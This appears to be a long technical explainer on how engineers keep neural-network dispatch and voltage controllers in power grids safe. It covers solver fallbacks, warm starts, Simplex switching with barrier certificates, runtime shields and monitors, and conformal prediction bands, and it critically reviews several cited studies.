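The solver needs a time limit that leaves enough time to carry out its solution. Engineers can gain time by starting the solver at the same time as the neural network and stopping it if the network's output passes the checks. This uses more computing power, but rejecting the network's output then causes no extra delay.

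### Why AC-OPF has no equally clean test

A gap test needs a permitted dispatch and a lower bound that can reach the optimal cost. The repairs for AC power flow sometimes fail, so the program may have no permitted dispatch to test. A tight bound is also harder to get because AC-OPF is non-convex, so even the best prices may give a bound below the optimal cost.

A convex relaxation, which replaces the AC equations with looser constraints, gives valid lower bounds. Taheri and Molzahn cite earlier neural networks that produce valid certificates by predicting the dual variables of two such relaxations.

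These certificates may be too weak to be useful. Suppose the cheapest AC dispatch costs $1,000 an hour and the best bound from the relaxation is $970. Even a perfect prediction would then have a gap of 3.1%, so a 2% limit would send every case like this to the solver. The solver's answer would exceed the limit too. It might also be only locally optimal, so handing over to an AC-OPF solver does not restore the cost guarantee that the DC version has. Tighter relaxations would help, and *Activate the Dual Cones* (2026) proposes a reformulation intended to provide one.

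### Warm starts

Engineers can also let the solver make every decision and use a neural network only to give it a starting point, called a warm start. If the solver converges, the result satisfies the limits of its model to within a small tolerance, even if the starting point was poor. But a poor starting point can slow the solver or stop it from converging.

The predicted dispatch itself is a poor warm start for the usual solvers. IPOPT, for example, is an interior-point solver, which keeps away from the limits by adding a penalty to the cost. For the line in the two-bus grid, the penalty is −t·ln(80 − g), which grows without bound as the flow g approaches 80 MW. The solver reduces the weight t step by step and so approaches the limit gradually. At high demand, the optimal dispatch lies exactly on the limit, where the penalty is infinite, so a solver started from a very accurate prediction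 has to move back from the limit.

The solver also keeps a multiplier for every limit and updates it at each iteration. In *WARP*, Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026) measured how much these multipliers matter on a 118-bus grid by giving IPOPT different parts of the known solution and counting its iterations over 50 test cases.

| Starting point | Average iterations |
|---|---|
| Solver's default, the middle of every variable's range | 22.6 |
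| Exact dispatch and voltages | 23.7 |
| The same, plus prices for power balance | 12.4 |
| The same, plus prices for all variable limits | 4.7 |
| The same, plus the final penalty weight | 3.3 |
| All of these, predicted by a neural network | 5.4 |

The neural network cut iterations by 76%, but perfect knowledge of the dispatch and voltages alone did not help. Earlier studies had reported 30% to 46% fewer iterations from predicting only these quantities. According to Suri and colleagues, those studies compared their predictions with a poor starting point (every voltage at 1 pu and every angle at zero) rather than with the solver's default.

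Taheri and Molzahn repeated this kind of test and measured solve times on 18 of their 19 grids, leaving out the one on which the normal start had failed. Starting from the complete solution, including its prices, IPOPT converged on all 18 and was typically 48% faster than from the normal start. On the 30,000-bus grid, the time fell from 165 to 38 seconds. These speedups are upper limits, because a real network's predictions contain errors.

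Of the 14 warm starts that supplied prices but only part of the dispatch and voltages, 12 typically slowed the solver down. Given only the generators' active power and the matching prices, the solver typically took 2.7 times as long. Given voltage magnitudes and their prices, it converged on only 10 of the 18 grids. The complete dispatch and voltages without any prices typically saved 14% of the solving time. This may differ from the 118-bus result because Taheri and Molzahn compared with the starting values in each grid's data file, while the 118-bus comparison used the middle of each range.

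A DC-OPF solution can serve as a warm start without any learning. It sometimes reduced the time needed to solve the AC problem, but the saving was no longer statistically significant after including the time to solve the DC-OPF. An engineer who relies on any warm start can guard against missing the deadline by running a second copy of the solver from its normal starting point.

### Learning which limits to include

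Learning can also make the solver's problem smaller. Security-constrained optimal power flow (OPF) requires a dispatch that stays within the limits both now and after any single failure. On a 2,000-bus grid, that means about 23 million limits, very few of which affect the result. A neural network can predict which limits will matter at the current demand, and the solver then includes only those.

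Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026), in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, compared learned constraint selection with a method that needs no learning and uses a fixed list of every limit reached in the training solutions. On a 500-bus grid, the full DC problem took about 173 seconds to solve. Learned selection cut this to 2.15 milliseconds, about 80,000 times faster, and the fixed list took 2.22 milliseconds. Dispatches from the learned selection broke a limit in 4.6% of the 3,000 test cases, while those from the fixed list broke none.

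The fixed list works well because an unnecessary limit does not change the answer. In the two-bus grid, the slack generator's 60 MW limit has no effect on the optimal dispatch, so including it only adds a little computing time. Leaving out the line limit, however, would put 100 MW on the line at a demand of 120 MW. The lists were also short, with a median of five limits across 43 grids.

Equipment outages make the fixed list less reliable. On the 118-bus grid, the list grew from nine limits to 57 when the researchers included cases with one line or generator out of service. Even a list of every limit reached in one group of outages missed a necessary limit in 16.9% of new outages. The figure was 2% on the 500-bus grid and zero on the 2,000-bus grid. Whether the limits come from the fixed list or the learned selection, a program can protect the grid by checking the finished dispatch against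 all the limits, adding any that the dispatch breaks and solving again. For the learned selection on the 118-bus grid, this check removed every violation and rarely needed a second round.

Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi found that learning does help with unit commitment, the decision about which power stations to switch on. Here an unnecessary choice costs money, because a running station burns fuel even when nobody needs its power. A neural network with a repair step produced a workable schedule for all 43 test days on the 118-bus grid and all 30 on the 500-bus grid. On the smaller grid, it was 161 times faster than the conventional solver and its schedules cost 2.9% more. On the larger grid, it was 16 times faster and its schedules cost 0.2% more. Without the repair step, 95% of the network's schedules on the smaller grid and all of those on the larger one failed to meet the requirements. All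 these results are for DC models.

### A solver with learned step sizes

In *Loop-OPF*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) built the neural network from the solver itself. Each layer runs one iteration of an existing DC-OPF method, which adjusts the prices and then the dispatch. In the two-bus grid, the line price rises while the flow is above 80 MW, making power from the cheap generator less attractive until the flow comes down. Training changes only the size of these adjustments.

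If Loop-OPF's iterations converge, the result is optimal and respects every limit, whatever step sizes the training produced. Each iteration takes the grid's layout as input, so the guarantee also holds after a line or generator outage. In a test on a 300-bus grid, each dispatch had to stay within the limits after any of 32 line outages. Loop-OPF achieved this in all 2,000 cases without any repair to the dispatch, while two ordinary neural networks did so in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases.

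Training roughly halved the number of iterations on the three grids with congested lines and made no visible difference on the fourth. Even so, Loop-OPF took 4,096 iterations to reach its final accuracy on the 1,354-bus grid, at 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds each, or about 6 to 8 seconds in total. HiGHS averaged about 9 milliseconds per case on the same grid in tests by Klamkin and colleagues. The hardware and the exact problems differed, but Loop-OPF has no evident speed advantage for a single DC-OPF.

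It always has a dispatch to return, which is its advantage under a deadline. Chehade and Zhu report that after 8,192 iterations, the worst line overload averaged less than 0.21 MW on every grid. The overload can be much larger after fewer iterations, and a low average does not rule out a large overload in a single case. If the method stops early, its prices still give a valid lower bound on the cost, but the dispatch may break a limit, so it needs a check, and perhaps a repair, before anyone uses it.

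## How is a controller that acts within seconds kept safe?

An inverter that corrects its voltage every few milliseconds cannot wait for a conventional solver, as a program can when it rejects a neural network's dispatch. Its fallback has to be a second, baseline controller that is always ready and follows a simpler rule that engineers have proven safe. Deciding when the baseline controller should take over is difficult, because a violation can become unavoidable while the grid is still within all its limits.

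### How permitted actions lead to an unavoidable violation

Suppose a bus has an upper voltage limit of 1.05 pu. Its voltage is 1.02 pu and rising by 0.04 pu per second. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, but the equipment behind it responds gradually, so it can only change how fast the voltage rises. In each second it can raise or lower that rate by up to 0.2 pu per second, and the rate never exceeds 0.1 pu per second. A badly trained neural controller raises the rate as quickly as it can:

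| Time (s) | Voltage (pu) | Rate of rise (pu/s) | Peak voltage with full braking from here (pu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.020 | 0.04 | 1.024 |
| 0.1 | 1.025 | 0.06 | 1.034 |
| 0.2 | 1.032 | 0.08 | 1.048 |
| 0.3 | 1.041 | 0.10 | 1.066 |

The voltage stays below 1.05 pu throughout, so a check of each action's immediate result would accept all three. But after the third, the voltage will exceed the limit whatever the controller does. When the controller brakes at full strength a, a voltage rising at rate r takes r/a seconds to level off, and it rises by another r²/(2a) in that time.

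A vehicle's braking distance follows the same formula. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) used it in *Neural Simplex Architecture* for a small rover that has to avoid obstacles. They call a state recoverable if the baseline controller can take over from that state and prevent any later violation. For the rover, this means its braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A controller can also make the voltage unstable by reacting too strongly. Suppose 1 pu of reactive power changes the voltage at a bus by 0.5 pu, and once a second the controller adjusts the reactive power by five times the voltage error. If the voltage is 0.02 pu too high, the controller removes 0.1 pu of reactive power, which leaves the voltage 0.03 pu too low. The next correction leaves it 0.045 pu too high. Each correction is in the right direction but too large, so the error grows by half each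 time.

### Safe sets and barrier certificates

A safe set is a set of states, all within the limits, that the grid never leaves while a given controller is acting. In the first example, the baseline controller brakes at full strength until the voltage stops rising, then holds it there. For a rising voltage v, let

h = 1.05 − v − r²/(2a)

Here h is the distance between the limit and the peak voltage after full braking. The states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set for the baseline controller.

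The function h is a barrier certificate, which means that it has two properties:

- h is negative in every state that breaks a limit.
- If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative while the baseline controller is acting.

The first property holds in the example because any voltage above 1.05 pu makes h negative. For the second, engineers calculate how fast h changes. During braking, the voltage rises at rate r while r itself falls at rate a, so

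dh/dt = −r + (r/a)·a = 0

The value of h therefore stays constant until the voltage stops rising. This calculation covers every possible starting point, so simulating them one by one is unnecessary.

Finding a suitable h for a real grid is the hard part. Damare, Roy and colleagues implemented two methods in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022). The first, sum-of-squares optimization, looks for a polynomial whose conditions can be written as sums of squares, which are never negative. The second trains a small ReLU network as a candidate h and checks it with a mixed-integer program, much like the worst-case calculations for optimization proxies.

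Sum-of-squares optimisation requires the grid's equations to be polynomials, and it needs much more computation as the number of variables grows. A general fourth-degree polynomial has 1,001 coefficients in 10 variables and about 4.6 million in 100. The method is therefore much easier to apply to a microgrid (a small grid that can run on its own) than to a national grid.

### When must the baseline controller take over?

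The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, combines a high-performance controller, here a neural network, with a baseline controller and a decision module. The decision module checks each action the network proposes before it takes effect. If the action could take the grid out of the baseline controller's safe set before the next check, the baseline controller acts instead. The safety proof does not involve the network's weights, so it holds for a network of any size or quality, provided the grid starts in a recoverable state.

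The simplest switching rule relies on the largest possible fall in h during one control period. In the voltage example, the worst action raises the rate at full strength. The voltage then rises at rate r, and the extra rise during braking, r²/(2a), also grows at rate r, so h falls at 2r. With r at most 0.1 pu per second and a period of 0.1 seconds, h can fall by at most

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 pu

The decision module therefore hands control to the baseline controller when h is 0.02 or less. At the start h is 0.026, so the neural controller may act. After 0.1 seconds h has fallen to 0.016, so the baseline controller takes over, and the voltage peaks at 1.034 pu.

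A more precise rule takes account of the action that the network actually proposes. Damare and colleagues estimate h at the end of the period with a Taylor expansion, which uses its present value and its rates of change, and subtract a bound λ on the error of the estimate. In its simplest form, with a control period of η, their rule is to switch if

h + η·(dh/dt) − λ ≤ 0

In the example, λ is 0.002. After 0.1 seconds, the network's proposal would make h fall at 0.12 pu per second. The estimate is 0.016 − 0.012 − 0.002 = 0.002, so the decision module accepts the action. At 0.2 seconds, the estimate is 0.002 − 0.016 − 0.002 = −0.016, so the baseline controller takes over. The voltage then peaks at 1.048 pu. The neural controller keeps control 0.1 seconds longer than under the simpler rule, but the remaining margin is only 0.002 pu.

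The error bound λ is valid only within a declared range of states, so the module also hands over control if the grid could leave that range before the next check.

The published proof has a small gap. The rule estimates h only at the end of the control period, and the proof uses this estimate as a lower bound for the whole period, which is valid only if h does not fall lower earlier in the period. Engineers could close the gap by checking the lowest value of h over the period. With control periods of a few milliseconds, the difference between the lowest value and the end value is probably small.

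### The Stony Brook microgrid tests

Damare and colleagues at Stony Brook University tested the method on a model of a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The model ran on RTDS, an industrial simulator that calculates the grid's behaviour in real time. The neural network had to keep the solar inverter's voltage within 3% of 480 volts. The baseline was a droop controller, a conventional rule that lowers the voltage setting as the inverter's reactive power output rises.

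The network had four hidden layers of 128 neurons and learned by trial and error from a million simulated steps. The researchers ran each controller from the same 100 starting states in three configurations. The last two columns show the voltage's average distance from its target after it had settled.

| Configuration | Settling time, neural | Settling time, baseline | Deviation, neural | Deviation, baseline |
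|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
| Solar and diesel, on their own | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Solar, diesel and battery, on their own | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The decision module never had to switch during these runs. The neural controller settled about a third faster, but the practical benefit may be modest because the baseline's average deviation was already tiny compared with the permitted 14.4 volts.

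To test the switching rule, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the baseline controller took over at an average of 492.1 volts, 2.3 volts below the limit. The switch came about three control periods, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

The researchers also searched for adversarial inputs by making small changes to 100,000 starting states. They found eight in the first configuration, six in the second and five in the third. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the neural network acted alone, but none did under Simplex. This protection depends on the decision module receiving correct measurements, so an attacker who also falsified those measurements might defeat it.

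In other runs, the researchers disconnected the diesel generator, or both the generator and the battery, after the voltage had settled. The neural controller kept the voltage within its much narrower target range, with an average drop of less than 0.2%. The researchers did not report any tests with short circuits.

The network ran on a computer outside the simulator. Each exchange between the two took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period of 3.2 milliseconds, so every action arrived one period late.

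### Returning control to the neural network

In the original Simplex architecture, once the baseline controller takes over, it keeps control until someone re-enables the other controller. The operator could therefore lose the network's better performance for a long time after a single bad proposal. Neural Simplex, the version by Phan and colleagues, retrains the network while the baseline controller is running and then returns control to the network automatically.

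If the neural network regained control as soon as the switching rule no longer applied, the two controllers could alternate every few milliseconds. Phan and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for returning control. The decision module either simulates the neural network's control for several steps and checks that no further switch would be triggered, or waits until the state is far enough from the switching boundary.

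Damare and colleagues return control when h is at least m times its current change per period and the grid would stay within its declared range for m periods. With m between 2 and 4, the baseline controller acted for an average of 7 to 19 periods (about 22 to 61 milliseconds) after an adversarial input.

They chose this rule by judgement, reasoning that it does not affect safety. But their published logic does not apply the switching test to the first action after control returns. Phan and colleagues avoid this problem by returning control only in states where no action can trigger the switching rule. Engineers could also apply the test to the first action.

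While the baseline controller acts, the network still proposes actions, but they are not carried out. A training program penalises the dangerous proposals and adjusts the network's weights. In the rover tests, the baseline controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 updates. The network triggered the switching rule in 100 of 1,000 test runs before this retraining and in eight afterwards.

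On the microgrid, retraining with m = 3 or 4 removed the violations from all 19 adversarial states, while some remained with m = 2. But the researchers retrained and tested the network on the same states, so the result does not show whether other adversarial states still exist. Changing the weights would invalidate a worst-case certificate for the network, but not the Simplex proof.

Training also has to include the network's mistakes. Phan and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum, a standard control problem of balancing a pole. In one version, they replaced every dangerous action with a safe one and trained the network only on the replacements. That network proposed a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the dangerous actions in the training data and penalised them, the network proposed none.

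### Stability built into the network

Engineers can also restrict the neural network's form so that the grid is stable whatever weights training produces. In one problem in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023), a controller sets how quickly each device changes its reactive power and must return every voltage to 1 pu. The conventional rule makes this rate proportional to the voltage error. A neural controller can use a learned function instead, provided it is monotone, meaning a larger error always produces a larger correction.

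Let eᵢ be the voltage error at bus i and qᵢ the reactive power that its device injects. The stability proof assumes that

- the errors depend linearly on reactive power, e = Xq + c, where c is constant and the matrix X is symmetric and positive definite,
- every bus has a device, which responds only to its own voltage by setting dqᵢ/dt = −fᵢ(eᵢ),
- and each fᵢ is continuous and increasing, with fᵢ(0) = 0.

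Under these assumptions, every voltage returns to 1 pu. The proof uses the quantity E = ½·eᵀX⁻¹e, which is positive unless all errors are zero. Since de/dt = −X·f(e), it follows that

dE/dt = −Σ eᵢ·fᵢ(eᵢ)

An increasing function that passes through the origin has the same sign as its input, so each product in the sum is positive unless its error is zero. E therefore keeps falling until every error is zero. A function that behaves like E is called a Lyapunov function.

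A ReLU network stays monotone if its weights are positive. One example is f(e) = 2·max(e, 0) + 3·max(e − 0.02, 0) for voltages above 1 pu, with a mirror image for voltages below. It lowers reactive power by 0.02 pu per second when the error e is 0.01 pu, and by 0.14 pu per second when e is 0.04 pu. Training can change how steep the function is in each part but cannot reverse its direction.

Frequency control works similarly. If demand has changed, the frequency may settle slightly away from its nominal value. A monotone controller pushes the frequency towards the settled value wherever that value lies, but a controller whose correction merely has the right sign around the nominal value may not. The usual proof assumes lines without losses, constant voltages and a settled state in which the angle across each line is below 90 degrees. It guarantees recovery only from states close enough to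 the settled one.

These theorems assume that the controller acts continuously. The controller that overcorrected once a second meets every other condition of the voltage theorem, yet its oscillation grows. The voltage would settle only if the controller acted more often than once every 0.8 seconds. A stability guarantee also doesn't limit how far a voltage rises before it returns, and a device that reaches its reactive power limit may be unable to bring the voltage back. A monotone controller may therefore still need a decision module to enforce the voltage limits.

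Rules that each device can follow on its own can also exclude stable settings. *A graph-theoretic view on the small-signal stability of inverter-based power grids* (2026) derives an exact condition for stability after small disturbances in inverter-based grids without losses, but this condition requires information about the whole grid. The paper's simpler local conditions are safe to use, but they leave out some ways the network stabilises the inverters and so reject some stable grids.

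### Simulating an action before carrying it out

A runtime shield simulates each proposed action and blocks it if the result would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested one for topology control, in which a neural network disconnects lines to relieve others. The shield calculated the line loadings one step ahead. If any line would exceed the threshold, the program did nothing instead of taking the proposed action. In one version of the controller, a network chose a switching goal and a second layer carried it out under the shield's supervision.

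Malik trained the networks on a simulated 14-bus grid and then forced a line out of service in 20 runs of up to 200 steps. The peak loading in the table is the highest on any line, averaged over the runs.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Network with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

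The shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary neural network, but peak loading still averaged 114% of the limit. This contradicts Malik's claim that the shield enforces the limits regardless of the network's quality. Blocking a harmful action helps only if the alternative is safe, and after an outage, doing nothing can lead to an overload. Simplex avoids this by switching to the baseline controller while that controller can still recover.

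A one-step simulation would also have accepted all three actions in the voltage example. Malik acknowledges that overloads can develop with a delay and suggests simulating several steps ahead. Each additional step takes computing time, and controllers that act within milliseconds have little of it.

The same networks ran on a larger grid without retraining. All four versions completed all 200 steps, including the network without a shield, whose peak loading of 88% was almost the same as the full system's 87%. The test therefore doesn't show that the shield was necessary. The preprint also gives this grid 118 buses but only 59 lines, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines, and it contains an instruction to replace two of its figures. Its results are at best a first indication that combining a shield with a better controller can help.

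### Certificates checked only on samples

Some stability criteria are called certificates although nobody has proven that they hold over the whole domain. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, trained neural networks to assess whether a grid is stable. In their criterion for microgrids, a small network at each bus calculates a number from the settings of that bus and its lines. If the number is negative at every bus, the criterion classifies the microgrid as stable after small disturbances.

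The criterion can be compared with an exact but centralised calculation, which describes small deviations with a set of linear equations and checks whether they all die out. The researchers repeatedly drew random settings, looked for unstable cases that the criterion had classified as stable, and added them to the training data. On a microgrid with 123 buses, they needed 412 rounds before a test of 40,000 settings found no mistake.

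By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 0.0075% for settings drawn in the same way, but does not prove it. When the researchers removed single buses from the 123-bus microgrid, the criterion wrongly classified some settings as stable in 2 of the 42 resulting grids. A criterion trained on a 4-bus microgrid did far worse on the 123-bus grid, where only 7% of the settings it classified as stable were actually stable.

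The sampled criterion does have an advantage over a proven one, because it turns down fewer safe settings. On the 123-bus grid, it appears to have recognised about 16% of the stable settings, compared with less than 7% for a condition that other researchers had derived mathematically. The paper defines these percentages as the share of stable settings missed, but its training results and conclusions make sense only if they are the share recognised.

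Han and colleagues had stronger evidence for a second criterion, an energy function for larger disturbances on transmission grids. For small grids, initially with 6 to 15 buses, a solver checked the required conditions over the whole declared range, within a small tolerance. The solver was too slow for larger grids, so they checked samples instead, using 100 million for each grid of 200 or more buses. They consider it "almost assured" that the function is valid on medium-sized grids, because the same small neural networks are used for grids of every size. This is plausible, but the proof for a 15-bus grid does not extend to a 200-bus grid.

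Samples can form part of a proof if engineers also know how quickly the function can change between them. Suppose the energy falls at a rate of 0.05 at one sample, and this rate can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. The energy then falls everywhere within a distance of 0.025 of the sample, and enough overlapping regions like this cover the whole domain. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) adds a Lipschitz verification stage after training a Lyapunov function for railway power supplies. However, at 20 samples per variable, covering the domain takes 400 samples for two variables and about 10 trillion for ten.

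### When the baseline's model is wrong

Like any certificate, the proof for a baseline controller depends on its grid model. The voltage example assumes that the controller can slow the voltage's rise by 0.2 pu per second every second. If the inverter is close to its reactive power limit, that figure may be only 0.15. The more precise switching rule hands over at 0.2 seconds, when the voltage is 1.032 pu and rising by 0.08 pu per second. With the weaker response, the voltage then peaks at 1.053 pu, above the limit. The simpler rule hands over 0.1 seconds earlier, and the voltage peaks at 1.037 pu. Switching early gives up some performance but leaves room for errors in the model.

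Damare and colleagues derived their certificates from a simplified model of the microgrid and compared it with the detailed simulation. Voltages in the two differed by 0.04% to 0.12% on average, depending on the configuration, and by at most 0.21%. In the switching test, the baseline controller took over at 0.46% below the limit, which would leave room for errors of this size. However, the switching rule does not deliberately allow for them. The researchers left noise and other uncertainty to future work and did not test the method on physical equipment.

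They calculated a separate certificate for each of the three configurations. If the diesel generator disconnects, the certificate for the previous configuration no longer proves anything, even though the neural controller handled such disconnections in the tests. A battery causes a similar problem because its equations change between charging and discharging, so the researchers considered only runs in which it stayed in one mode. Engineers can prepare a certificate for every configuration they expect, but the decision module then has to identify which one applies.

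## How does an operator know that a guarantee still holds?

Demand can leave the declared domain, a line can fail or someone can replace the network's weights, and the certificate will not show it. Operators therefore need runtime monitors, which check the inputs, the output or the state of the grid during operation. One example is the decision module that monitors a fast controller's barrier certificate. Some monitors are exact, but statistical ones will sometimes be wrong.

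### One check for each assumption

| Assumption behind the certificate | Runtime check | Type | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is inside the declared domain | Evaluate the inequalities that define the domain | Exact for the measured values | Use the fallback solver or baseline controller |
| The grid has the verified layout | Compare switch positions with that layout | Exact if the reported positions are correct | Load a certificate for the new layout, or use the fallback |
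| No limit is lower than in the proof | Compare present ratings with those in the proof | Exact if the ratings are correct | Use the fallback with the lower limits |
| The grid model matches the grid | Compare measurements with the model's predictions | Statistical | Find the wrong component and add a margin, or use the fallback |
| The network and its software are unchanged | Compare a checksum and rerun stored test inputs | Practically exact for the file, a sample for the software | Take the network out of service |

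The domain check is the simplest. In the two-bus grid, it is 60 ≤ d ≤ 120. In the largest domain that Chen and colleagues used, every load must be between 75% and 125% of its reference value, with at most 10 percentage points between the highest and the lowest. A computer can check this for thousands of loads in well under a millisecond.

Engineers should narrow the accepted range of meter readings to allow for errors and delays. If the demand meter in the two-bus grid can be wrong by 2 MW, demand is certain to be inside the domain only when the meter reads 62 to 118 MW. If demand can also change by 3 MW before the next dispatch, the range shrinks to 65 to 115 MW. The duality-gap test does not require this range check.

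Comparing layouts is just as easy, but the reported switch positions may be out of date. On some local distribution grids, operators do not know the exact layout. *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies voltage control under this condition. Yeh's doctoral thesis at Caltech (2026) describes a controller for such grids that learns while it operates and provably makes only a finite number of mistakes. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for a known layout, which allows no mistakes.

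Engineers can check that the network is unchanged by computing a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single weight. The hash does not cover the software that runs the network, which may round numbers differently after an update. Engineers can therefore store the verified version's outputs for some inputs, then rerun those inputs after every update and compare the results. This reveals only differences that affect the outputs for those inputs.

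### Testing the grid model against measurements

Every meter reading contains some noise, so a small difference between a measurement and the model's prediction proves nothing. Wang (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification*, tests each component, such as a line, by adding up its squared differences over many readings:

T = Σ (difference / σ)²

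Here σ is the typical size of the noise. If the model is right and the noise follows a normal distribution, T follows a chi-squared distribution, so a program can calculate how often noise alone would produce a value this large.

Suppose σ is 1 MW and a line's measured flow is 2 MW above the prediction. Noise alone causes a difference at least this large about once in 22 readings, or 13 times a day with a reading every five minutes. If all 12 readings in an hour are 2 MW too high, T is 48, which noise alone would reach about three times in a million. The test therefore needs time to detect a small error, and the neural controller keeps acting on the wrong model until then.

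Testing many components also produces more false alarms. With 120 lines and a 5% false alarm rate for each, about six sound lines would be flagged by chance. Wang uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold to the number of tests so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of the flagged components are sound. The procedure does not limit how many faulty components the test misses.

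### Repairing a dispatch when part of the model is wrong

A repair step that relies on a wrong model can replace one bad dispatch with another and still report success. Wang's method re-estimates each flagged component from the measurements, then takes a weighted average of this estimate and the model's value. The estimate gets more weight the further it is from the model's value, relative to the estimate's typical error. The method then adds a safety margin for the flagged components and solves a linear program to find the cheapest change that meets the corrected limits.

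The main test used a 73-bus grid with 120 lines, whose true limits came from real weather data for Phoenix, Arizona. Hot, calm and sunny hours reduced the capacity of exposed lines to 50–60% of its assumed value. A repair that used the original limits overloaded a line in 11% of the test hours. Wang's method identified all 19 exposed lines and kept 98% of dispatches within the true limits. A uniform margin kept only 91% within them, even though Wang had chosen its size using the test results, and it cost 5.1% more than a repair that used the true limits. With a fixed margin of 15%, the share fell to 77%, which was worse than with no margin, probably because the grid could not accommodate it in some hours.

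Wang also tested other kinds of model error. On six transmission grids whose models had wrong line reactances, ordinary repair succeeded in 58.9% of cases and Wang's method in 98.3%. On a 33-bus distribution grid whose model understated the lines' resistance, ordinary repair succeeded in 1% of cases and Wang's method in 100%. Each repair with Wang's method took about 45 milliseconds, slightly longer than an ordinary repair.

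The proof is weaker than the word "certified" in the paper's title suggests. The solver guarantees that the dispatch meets the corrected limits. The proof that it also meets the real limits assumes that the margins are larger than the remaining model errors, which the formula for the margins does not ensure. Suppose the model gives the line in the two-bus grid a limit of 80 MW, while measurements suggest 70 MW with a typical error of 1 MW. The formula puts 99% of the weight on the measurements, which gives 70.1 MW, and at a 5% risk it adds a margin of only 0.16 MW. If the real limit is 69 MW, one typical error below the measured value, the dispatch can still overload the line by 0.9 MW. Components that pass the test get no margin. The 98% is therefore a test result, not a guaranteed rate.

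### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction is a more general way to turn past errors into a margin. It needs no assumption about the shape of the noise and works with any model. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis (2026), in *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems*, apply it to voltages and line flows. For an upper limit, the procedure has three steps:

1. Collect n past cases that played no part in training, and record by how much the true value exceeded the prediction in each.
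2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a miss rate α, take the error at position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Add this error to each new prediction to get the upper end of the band. If it is above the limit, raise an alarm.

With 99 past cases and a miss rate of 1%, k is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the band is the largest error seen. Suppose that error is 3 MW. If the predicted flow in the two-bus grid is 76 MW, the actual flow could be as high as 79 MW, which is acceptable. If the predicted flow is 78 MW, the actual flow could be as high as 81 MW, which raises an alarm.

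With 99 past cases and one new case, there are 100 errors. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new error has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest. By the same argument, n past cases cannot support a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi used this kind of calibration to decide how many grid limits a solver should include. With about 40 past cases, the lowest miss rate they could certify was 2.4%.

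The past cases used for calibration must also be ones the method has not already used. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi first ranked the limits by how often they had mattered, then calibrated how many to include. When they used the same cases for both steps, the list missed a necessary limit in 16.4% of new cases, although the target was 5%.

### What a 1% miss rate allows

At one decision every five minutes, a 1% miss rate means about 1,050 misses a year. A miss does not always cause a violation, since the real flow can be above the band and still below the limit. But conformal prediction does not bound the size of a miss, so after 99 errors of up to 3 MW, the next could be 3.1 MW or 300 MW.

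The 1% miss rate is also an average over all the sets of past cases that engineers might have collected. Some sets contain no large errors, and the band is then too narrow for as long as operators use it. With 99 past cases, there is a 37% chance that the actual miss rate is above 1% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%, which would mean more than 3,150 misses a year. Using more past cases reduces this variation.

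The guarantee also covers only the average across conditions, not each condition separately. If 95% of dispatches happen in ordinary weather with no misses and 5% happen in winter peaks with a 20% miss rate, the average miss rate is 1%, but all the misses happen in winter peaks, when the grid is least able to absorb them.

Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis reduce this problem by calculating a separate band for each line and each number of simultaneous outages, from one to five. They tested a neural network that predicts voltages after outages, and calculated line loadings from those voltages. The bands had a target coverage of 90%. In the table, DC power flow is the linear calculation that operators commonly use for this screening.

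| Method | Overloads found | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| **118-bus grid** | | |
| DC power flow | 80.1% | 10.2% |
| Network trained on one and two outages | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Same, with conformal bands | 93.1% | 32.5% |
| **24-bus grid** | | |
| DC power flow | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Network trained on single outages | 19.9% | 7.1% |
| Same, with conformal bands | 52.1% | 13.1% |

On the 118-bus grid, the bands cut the share of missed overloads from 26% to 7% but caused more false alarms. The network trained only on single outages did far worse on the smaller grid, where it detected 43% of overloads with five simultaneous outages, even with the bands. The paper's conclusion, however, gives a figure above 90% for all outage levels.

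A valid 90% band can still produce this poor result, because the 90% refers to all loadings of a line, most of which may be harmless, while the detection rate counts only the overloads. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes Mondrian conformal prediction, a version that can calibrate separately on cases that respect a limit and cases that break it. But to certify a 1% miss rate among overloads, engineers need at least 99 example overloads. For a well-run grid, most of these would have to come from simulations.

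### Why a new controller needs a wider band

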